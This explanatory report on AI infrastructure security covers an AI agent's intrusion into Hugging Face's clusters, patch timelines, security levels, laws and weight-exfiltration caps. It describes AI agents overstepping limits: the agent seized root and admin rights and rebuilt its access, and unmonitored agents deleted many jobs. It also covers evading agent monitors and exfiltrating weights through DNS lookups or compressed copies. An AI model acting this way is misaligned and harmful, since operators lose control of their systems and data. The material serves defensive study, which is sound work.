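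RDMA offers some protection because a program has to open a region of its memory and share a key before another machine can read or write there. But workers that serve the same model have already shared these keys, so an intruder on one worker can use that worker's access to the others' memory. Operators therefore need to separate tenants in the network equipment, with partitions on InfiniBand or separate virtual networks on Ethernet. Some network cards can also filter the traffic before it reaches the host. Any test of the separation should include the GPU network.

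Name lookup is another common gap. Programs find each other by name, so an operator who blocks all outgoing traffic usually has to make an exception for the cluster's name server. If that server also looks up outside names, it forwards each of those queries to a server the name's owner controls. An intruder can put stolen data into the names a worker looks up and collect it from their own name server, even though the worker never connects to the internet. The method is slow because a name has at most 253 characters. A password fits in one lookup, but one worker's 50-gigabyte share of a large model's weights would take more than 300 million lookups.

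Package services often stay open for similar reasons. An intruder who controls what a package proxy requests may be able to send data out through it. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes more broadly that limited network access doesn't stay limited for long.

Production workers rarely need unrestricted use of either service. Operators can configure the workers' name server to resolve only a short approved list of outside names. They can also put all the necessary packages into the container image, so a running worker doesn't need to contact a package service. Research machines are harder to restrict because people install new software on them all the time.

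### Alerts that reach someone on a Saturday

Hugging Face detected the intrusion when a system based on language models connected reports of suspicious activity from several monitoring tools. The company presented this as a success in its first notice, but added in a later timeline that the system had failed to raise the alert's severity and call the staff on duty. The intruder's last recorded action was on Monday at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut its network access and almost 40 hours after it gained control of other clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

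A faster response might have contained the intrusion. The intruder began reading credentials on the worker more than nine hours before it became root on one node, and it then took nearly three hours to gain administrator rights on other clusters. A person who trusted the alert could have acted in that time, but staff would learn to ignore alerts if too many were false.

The intruder asked the cluster which actions its stolen accounts could perform, a request unusual enough to make a good alert. Some legitimate programs do this too, so trackr.live suggests recording normal behavior for a couple of weeks and then investigating requests from unexpected accounts. Requests for new tokens are too common for an alert on every one to be useful. A better alert would flag a node that requests a token for a program that isn't running there. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the logs needed for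 both checks are off by default.

Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends looking for the results of an attack instead of particular malicious files. Examples include a dataset worker starting a command shell or a credential being used from a new place. Elastic doesn't claim that its rules would catch every version of the attack. It also lists behavior typical of an automated intruder, such as repeating a command that has already worked, but advises using this only as supporting evidence.

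The intruder had set up its malicious containers to restart across eleven nodes, so deleting them would not have been enough. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. A response plan therefore has to cover network connections, credentials and compromised nodes together. Operators can also let the monitoring system isolate a node before a person responds. A false alarm would do little harm on a worker that converts datasets, but on a node that runs part of a large model it could interrupt service for every user of that model, so an operator may prefer to wait a few minutes for a person to decide.

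The staff also had to work out what the intruder had taken. A simple search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets it contained, because the intruder had compressed and scrambled its messages. Hugging Face used language models to decode the messages and reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini reports that safeguards in Anthropic's Opus and Fable models blocked much of this work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

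## How quickly must known flaws be patched, and what slows it?

Network rules and narrow credentials limit what intruders can do after getting in. Patching removes the flaw that would let them in, but it only protects machines patched before an attack. In 2026, attackers tried to exploit new flaws in AI software within a day of publication, while many organizations take weeks to install a fix.

### From discovery to the last update

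Usually, someone discovers a flaw, the developers write a fix, a public notice called an advisory describes the flaw, attackers start exploiting it, and operators install the fix. Anthropic explains that, by convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

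Attackers can start exploiting a flaw before it is disclosed. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) describes five machines that were already exploiting a flaw 42 days before researchers published their findings about it. Even an operator who updated on the day of the advisory would have done so after the attacks began.

A machine's exposure window is the time between the first attack anywhere and that machine's update, or zero if the update comes first. If attacks begin 12 hours after an advisory, a machine updated 10 hours after the advisory has no exposure window, and one updated after 20 days has a window of 19.5 days. The window measures how long a machine was at risk, and many machines go through a long window without being attacked.

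### The attacks on LMDeploy and Langflow

The inference engine LMDeploy had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in its image-loading code. It fetched any image a user linked to without checking whether the address was on the operator's own network. GitHub added the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, to its main list of advisories on April 21, 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attack on one of the security company's honeypots (decoy servers) 12 hours and 31 minutes later.

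The attacker sent ten requests from one address in eight minutes. The attacker tried to reach the cloud's metadata service, looked for databases on the server, and tested whether the server could contact outside sites. The attacker also tried a command that disconnects one engine from another. That command had nothing to do with pictures, but LMDeploy accepted it without a login by default.

The attack came three and a half days after LMDeploy's developers published the advisory in their own code repository on April 18. Sysdig counts from a later date because such notices can't easily be searched and people see them only if they follow the project. An operator who did follow it had almost seven times as long to react as Sysdig's count implies.

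Langflow is a visual tool for building AI agents, and its servers often hold keys to model providers and databases. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The first attack came about 20 hours after the advisory, and by about 25 hours an attacker was copying the settings that hold a server's keys. Within two days, Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses. Four of them sent the same test and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two shared a server.

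No public attack code existed in either case, but the advisories named the vulnerable part of the program, which was apparently enough for attackers to write their own. According to the newsletter Security Unlocked, attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program for data science, even sooner after its disclosure.

| Software | Class of flaw | Time from advisory to first known attack |
|---|---|---|
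| Marimo | Remote code execution without a login | Within 10 hours |
| LMDeploy | SSRF | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| Langflow | Remote code execution without a login | About 20 hours |

### What honeypots can and cannot show

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost anything that connects to it is a scan or an attack. It can show that somebody was exploiting a flaw by a certain time and what they tried to take, but the first attack may have come earlier. Sysdig set up its vulnerable LMDeploy and Langflow servers only after the advisories were published, so they could not have recorded attacks before publication.

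Honeypots are weak evidence of how many real servers attackers broke into. These decoy servers attract attackers who scan the whole internet but miss those who target a particular company. The LMDeploy case rests on a single visitor, and CISA's KEV catalog did not include the flaw when Sysdig described the attack. The case is good evidence that attackers can act within a day, but not that they attacked LMDeploy servers widely.

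### How AI software compares

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity) reports that 495 flaws in software of all kinds, including 28 in AI products, were added to the company's own Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in the first half of 2026. Across all 495, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% the year before.

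CrowdSec collects reports from about 500,000 production servers, so its data avoids the honeypots' main weakness. Of the 332 exploited flaws it tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026, attackers used 36% within a day of publication and another 27% within a week.

The two companies count different flaws, which helps explain the gap between a median of 80 days and these figures. CrowdSec counts only flaws that attackers can reach on servers exposed to the internet. VulnCheck also counts flaws in desktop programs and old flaws whose first known use came years after publication. CrowdSec's figures are the better comparison for a public inference server, and compared with them, the attacks on LMDeploy and Langflow were fast but not unusual.

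Both sets of figures leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its catalog for every 100 new CVEs. An operator who treats every advisory as urgent will therefore waste most of the effort.

### Why GPU fleets update slowly

Before updating a node, an operator has to drain it, which means giving it no new work and waiting for its current work to finish. A chat reply finishes within minutes, but a training job may run for weeks across hundreds of nodes, and restarting one node can stop the whole job. The operator then has to wait until the job saves its progress, or lose some of the work. When a model is split across two nodes, as in the 16-GPU example, the operator has to take both out of service together.

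Software versions also have to match. Developers build each engine release for a particular version of PyTorch, which needs a suitable version of CUDA, which needs a recent enough driver. If a small engine fix comes only in the newest release, installing it can require changing all four. Driver fixes are especially disruptive because every program using the node's GPUs has to stop, and the node usually has to restart. Developers can reduce the need for these upgrades by also fixing older release series, as LiteLLM's did in December.

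An updated engine may answer the same prompt differently. New GPU routines can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, and that can change one token and then the rest of the answer. Operators have to run a set of test questions and check whether the scores, speed and refusals have changed, because comparing the old and new texts isn't enough.

Patching is easier with spare machines, which few operators of expensive GPUs have. Caution about updates is also reasonable. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) includes a halt to US air traffic caused by a router upgrade in its list of recent incidents. A bad update to a serving engine would do less harm, but it could take down a service without any attack.

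### Updating 1,000 nodes

In a rolling update, an operator updates a few nodes at a time while the others keep serving users. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 nodes, the operator updates 20 at a time, and each batch takes 45 minutes. The 50 batches take 37.5 hours, and the fleet runs with 2% less capacity until they finish.

If the operator had started this update when GitHub listed the LMDeploy flaw, it would have finished 16 batches before the first attack, leaving those 320 nodes with no exposure window. The last batch's window would have been 25 hours, and the average over all 1,000 nodes about 8.6 hours. The table shows how other choices would have changed the result.

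| Plan | Total time | Nodes updated before the attack | Longest exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes at a time, starting immediately | 37.5 hours | 320 | 25 hours |
| 50 nodes at a time, starting immediately | 15 hours | 800 | 2.5 hours |
| 20 at a time, after a day of testing | 61.5 hours | 0 | 49 hours |
| 20 at a time, with four hours to drain each batch | 237.5 hours | 40 | 225 hours |

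Larger batches speed up the rollout considerably, but taking out 50 nodes at once reduces capacity by 5%. Updating the nodes that receive public requests first has almost no drawback, and if there are 200 of them, an operator can finish them in 7.5 hours. An operator who had acted on the notice in LMDeploy's own repository would have updated the whole fleet with almost two days to spare, assuming the fixed version was already available.

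Most organizations are far slower than any of these plans. Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's yearly data breach report, which gives a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw. According to the Verizon report, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A 37.5-hour rollout takes less than a tenth of 20 days, so most of the delay probably comes before the first node restarts, while people notice the advisory, decide whether it matters and schedule the work.

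### What the number of advisories shows

Engines that change quickly produce many advisories. Shi and colleagues counted 31 CVEs for vLLM, which is a reason to plan for frequent updates. If the operator in the example had to update the engine every week, some nodes would be out of service more than a fifth of the time.

CVE counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, so a rising count for vLLM would not show that its code was getting worse. Garrity found that the number of new CVEs for all software rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

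A low CVE count can also be misleading. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had the same kind of pickle flaw as vLLM but no CVE. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Of 97 flaws that open-source projects fixed after Anthropic reported them, nine had no public advisory, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. An operator who updates only after an advisory would have missed those nine fixes. How developers respond to reports is a better guide to quality than the count, especially whether they search for similar flaws when they fix one.

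### Choosing what to fix first

Operators can rank flaws in several ways, and each uses different information.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe an attack could be | Usually ignores the operator's own setup |
| KEV catalog | Whether attackers have used the flaw | Lists a flaw only after attacks, and misses many |
| EPSS | The estimated chance of an attack in the next 30 days | Has little to go on for new flaws in specialized software |
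| Reachability | Whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code | Takes work, and the answer can change with a setting |

CVSS is the easiest to use, but too many flaws have high scores. The KEV catalog is much shorter, but it omits many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its own honeypots, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. The missing flaws included two in Langflow that attackers had used to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Operators of AI software should therefore check more than one list.

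The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes from FIRST, an association of security response teams. It uses data on a flaw and on past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw soon. EPSS helps sort thousands of older flaws but is less useful on the first day, when the attackers Sysdig observed were already at work.

Whether an attacker can reach a flaw depends on the operator's own system. For example, attackers could not use vLLM's video flaw to take over a server that offered no video model. Tools can trace which functions a program calls, but Python programs often choose which functions to call while running. In the Transformers flaws, a model's configuration file determined which code ran, so a tool that examined only the program might have missed it. A finding that a flaw is unreachable is a good reason to delay the fix, but not to skip it.

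CISA (2026) combined several of these ideas in a June 10 directive for US federal agencies, replacing a rule that gave nearly all flaws in the catalog the same deadline. Agencies now consider whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total control. According to Tenable, the deadlines are three, 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next upgrade. At one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

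An agency with 100,000 open cases would thus have about 1,000 urgent ones. This is the directive's greatest strength, because staff can finish a list of that length. Its deadlines are still too slow for the fastest attacks. An agency would probably have had three days to patch an exposed Langflow server, even before the flaw entered the catalog, but the first attack came in less than one. For some of the worst flaws, the directive also requires agencies to check whether an intruder got in before the update. Other operators should do the same whenever a system was exposed to attack for any time before the patch, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder or cancel stolen keys.

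### Flaws that no patch closes

Some flaws stay open no matter how fast the operator works, because the developers haven't released a complete fix. They may dispute that the flaw exists, as Ray's developers did, or decline to fix it, as vLLM's did for their old engine. They may also fix only part of it, as SGLang's did, or release the fix late. LMCache's fix appeared nine days after the flaw became public. Until a full fix is available, operators need a compensating control, a measure that lowers the risk of an unpatched flaw.

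To find a workaround, an operator can list what the attack needs and remove one of those conditions. The LMDeploy attack needed a server that accepted links to pictures, followed them to internal addresses, and got something useful back. Sysdig's recommendations for operators who can't update remove different conditions.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy that removes picture links | Fetching internal addresses | Commands that don't involve pictures |
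| Turning off vision models | The same | The same commands; users also lose a feature |
| A metadata service that requires a session token | Theft of cloud credentials through the flaw | Scanning of the internal network |
| Egress control | Contact with most other machines | Services on the server itself |

The token requirement is a setting on Amazon's cloud that Sysdig considers the most worthwhile measure against this kind of flaw. A program has to request the token with a type of web request that LMDeploy's image loader could not send. The setting would have been much weaker against Hugging Face's intruder, who could run code on the worker and so send any kind of request.

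No single control in the table would have stopped everything the attacker tried. A proxy that removed picture links but forwarded all paths would still have let through the command to disconnect engines. A list of permitted paths would have blocked that command, so the operator needs both controls.

Detection can also compensate for a missing patch. The attackers who got into Langflow ran system commands and sent the results to an outside server, and Sysdig sells monitoring rules that, like Elastic's, look for such behavior. But a person may respond too slowly to stop the attack. The whole LMDeploy session lasted eight minutes, so an alert read ten minutes later can only help with the cleanup.

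Compensating controls tend to become less effective over time. For example, someone adds a second route around the proxy, or turns the vision models back on because a customer wants them. Operators who rely on such a control should record which flaw it covers, test it with harmless requests, and set a date for reviewing it. If a software's maintainers dispute a flaw or decline to fix it, there may never be a patch, so the operator has to either keep the control permanently or replace the software.

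### How AI changes the race

AI can find flaws, write attacks and write fixes, but it has not sped up all three equally. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of those flaws.

The gap between findings and fixes has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public record on November 2. In the eight weeks before that, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

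VulnCheck is too harsh in treating these numbers as a failure of the project. The record probably misses many fixes, since Anthropic had made only 19% of the findings public and VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the record covers only open-source software. If partners such as Microsoft or Cisco use Mythos to repair their own products, those fixes don't appear.

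The people who review reports are clearly a bottleneck. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanner. They rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic reports in its record that 94.2% of findings were correct, but these may include real coding mistakes that developers don't regard as security problems. Reviewing such reports takes time even when they are accurate.

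Many reviewers are volunteers. Gascón (2026) describes in *Newsletter #017* how the OpenJS Foundation team that issues CVEs for JavaScript projects stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6 so its members could rest. They watched for emergencies, and none came. Even with the break, the team published 34 CVEs in September, more than in any earlier month.

Attackers need much less cooperation. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, on Firefox security fixes that were visible in the browser's public code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Open-source inference engines also develop their fixes in public, so an attacker may be able to start before there is an advisory or a new release to install.

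Even a rough idea of an unpublished flaw may be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents did this. Open-source projects therefore take a risk when they share early warnings widely, although large operators need these warnings to prepare their updates.

These experiments show what attackers could do, but the evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, roughly the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. However, researchers reported most of these 1,061 flaws so that developers could fix them, and the figure excludes flaws that attackers found with their own models and kept secret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability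 Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published three months after Garrity's period ended, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Even if the first attack came the moment the advisory appeared, the average exposure window across the 1,000-node fleet would rise only from 8.6 hours to about 19. Waiting 20 days to start patching would add far more. AI could help defenders most with the slow steps, such as matching advisories to installed versions, adapting fixes to older releases and testing an updated engine's answers. People would still have to approve the changes, and the nodes would still have to restart.

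Machine-checked proofs could rule out some flaws in advance, so that no patch is needed. In such a proof, a computer verifies each step of an argument that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory. Specialists used to need years to prove this for even a small operating system, but language models can now do much of the work. Proving this property for the JPEG 2000 decoder would have ruled out the memory error that let attackers take over vLLM servers with a video. It would not have helped with the pickle flaws, which were not memory errors. A proof could have protected LMDeploy only if someone had first specified which addresses the image loader was allowed to contact.

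## How much protection do standards, laws and laboratories require?

Operators largely decide for themselves how fast to patch and how closely to guard a model's weights. The best-known yardstick for these decisions is the set of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organization RAND (2024). Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. RAND offers the levels as a guide, not a mandatory standard.

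### Five levels, five attackers

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting old flaws to bribing staff. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers made it necessary. Each level also includes all the defenses from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Infrastructure measures it adds |
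|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; production updates within 21 days |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central weight stores on unshared machines; restricted interfaces to the weights; critical production updates within seven days |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate weight storage; output limits enforced in hardware; confidential computing |
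| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key hardware |

The largest change in daily work comes at SL3, where even authorized researchers can no longer read the weights directly. They send requests through an interface that returns only results, use a machine that limits its total output, or work in an isolated room. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. It also notes that many popular debugging tools break these rules. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important limits.

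The seven-day deadline at SL3 is much shorter than the median of about 20 days that Sysdig reported, but it would still have been too long for the LMDeploy flaw.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and no company has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

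### Work on the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from several laboratories, has since drafted a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Their design has no connection to outside networks. The most valuable weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed code can run. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

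The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, so it avoids the problem of serving the public from an isolated network. It also depends on chips that don't exist yet. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the server's processor to isolate their memory, while the draft calls for GPUs that do this themselves. The group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could then switch to it within six months.

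RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It proposes data centers that only run trained models, with one-way data links and software that rarely changes, and concludes that companies can build them today with proven technology. These restrictions make the centers unsuitable for most services, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion about feasibility isn't based on a working example.

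### What the law requires

Four recent sets of rules cover parts of the problem. Three apply to companies that develop very large models, and the fourth applies to companies that sell software or hardware.

| Rules | Who is covered | What they demand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk" | A stated security goal; protection of weights and physical infrastructure; reports of serious breaches within five days | The EU's AI Office |
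| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; incident reports within 15 days | The state's attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers above the same revenue threshold | A similar framework; incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
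| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | A first report within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | National authorities |

The EU code is the most specific about infrastructure. Its measures include encrypting stored weights, registering every device that holds them, and limiting the output of programs that can read them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's general duty to protect such models and their physical infrastructure. They can show compliance in other ways. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

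California's SB 53 leaves the level of security to the developer. A large developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, publish the description and follow it. A company with weak security could therefore comply by describing it accurately, although publication exposes the company to criticism. The duty to report stolen weights is narrow, because the law counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The state may never receive a report if someone quietly copies the weights, which is what most thieves would want to do.

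New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for reports. Neither state requires an outside audit of a developer's infrastructure.

The Cyber Resilience Act matters more for the serving stack. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users, which could give operators earlier warning of attacks on commercial drivers or gateways. Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties. The act's wider rules on secure design apply only from December 2027.

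A hospital that runs an open model on vLLM for its own staff falls outside all four sets of rules, unless it also develops large models or sells digital products. Privacy law may require it to protect patients' data, but none of these rules requires it to close the engine's internal ports.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST's security guidance is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the agency's draft SP 800-239, which analyzes threats to data centers built for AI, identifies gaps in their security and recommends basic measures. The draft builds on experience with supercomputers, which have similar networks and schedulers.

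More detailed guidance may follow. NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for data center standards from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's main catalog of security controls, so companies already using it can see what is new.

Ordinary standards don't always suit AI clusters. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from a US think tank, monitoring methods that work in an office network may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI cluster. Deciding whether to isolate a suspicious machine is also harder when isolating it wastes expensive computing time.

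NIST's guidance can gain some force indirectly. A government customer can write it into a contract. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, so a developer that ignores the final version of SP 800-239 may have to defend that choice in public.

### What laboratories say they have in place

Laboratories' safety frameworks mostly describe what the laboratories intend to do. Google DeepMind, for example, uses RAND's security levels to recommend protection for dangerous models, but these recommendations don't show which controls are running. Anthropic has published more about its actual controls, though nearly all of this comes from the company itself.

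In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced more than 100 security controls for the weights of its most capable models. Two people must authorize access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. The company designed the controls mainly to stop skilled attackers who don't work for a state. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

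Anthropic expanded its security work in April 2026, after its Mythos model made it a more attractive target. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, its internal services verify each other's identity, and fewer accounts have standing access to weights. A lack of similar controls helped the intruder at Hugging Face.

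Anthropic's latest risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The public version removes the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. That may deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the controls. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop nation-states that use previously unknown flaws.

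Outside assessment is much more limited. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise provides useful evidence about the monitoring, but it didn't test whether a thief could reach the weights. Gaps in monitoring also matter for infrastructure. On one cluster with very sensitive resources, unmonitored AI agents deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about the agents only because of the deletions.

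### How a bandwidth cap works

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. It takes advantage of the weights being far larger than most of the answers the model produces. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, but about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second.

RAND's SL4 is far stricter, with a suggested limit on all connections combined of about 5% of the weights' size per year. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

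| What the thief copies | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At RAND's SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| A reduced copy, 250 GB | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| A heavily reduced copy, 100 GB | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 2 years |

The lower rows matter because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Many models store each weight in 16 bits but still work fairly well with four, which cuts the data to a quarter. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how such compression weakens a cap. RAND advises operators to assume the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size.

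A cap set at a moderate speed mainly gives defenders time, so its value depends on how quickly they respond. Hugging Face's staff cut off their intruder almost 40 hours after it took over other clusters. At one megabyte a second, a thief could remove about 140 gigabytes in that time, enough for the heavily reduced copy.

A cap also fails if a thief can bypass it by finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine, carrying out a disk, or taking over the account that sets the cap. Enforcing the cap in hardware removes the last option for a remote intruder. A cap doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers. It also doesn't protect research ideas, which, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, can leak in a short conversation.

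A patient thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer before it leaves the server, and releasing it only if it matches an incoming request. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of such a check and run it on production traffic.

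How much a limit on outgoing data restricts a data center depends on what its machines do. Suppose a center serves 10,000 people at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The answers alone need two megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in less than six days. Under RAND's SL4 limit, the same center could serve only about eight people. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out the users' answers, so somebody should notice, but a thief who used a tenth of it might go unnoticed.

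Operators can reduce the traffic. Text compresses much better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing answers and setting a lower cap. It also proposes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full reply and the strongest model only answers its short questions. Images need more bandwidth, but an operator can handle them on separate machines and apply the strict limit to the machines that hold the language model.

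The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about caps on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view can be right for some systems. A strict cap suits an internal research model that sends out a few pages of text, but a busy public service would need a cap so high that a determined thief could still steal a lot of data. Even a loose cap has a practical benefit, since Anthropic found that introducing a cap forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems.

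### The dispute over speed

Supporters of the highest security levels argue that companies have to start early because buildings and chips take years to change. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to order suitable hardware and plan suitable buildings now so that they can adopt SL5 later. This would limit the immediate loss of speed, but laboratories would have to pay for preparations they may never use.

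The main objection to isolating researchers is that a company that does so will fall behind competitors that don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026, when it made RAND's SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put required protections in place. Anthropic argued that falling behind would be bad for safety. It didn't weaken its existing protections, but any company could use the same argument to postpone expensive security indefinitely. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem and proposes a national effort.

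Anthropic's experience offers some evidence for both sides. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and was measuring how much this reduced productivity. It also planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. The prototypes didn't include equally strict physical security, and the company hasn't published its productivity measurements, which would help most to settle the argument.

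Time may be the harder constraint. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard for a laboratory approaching that point, but they don't expect SL5 to be available until 2028 or 2029.
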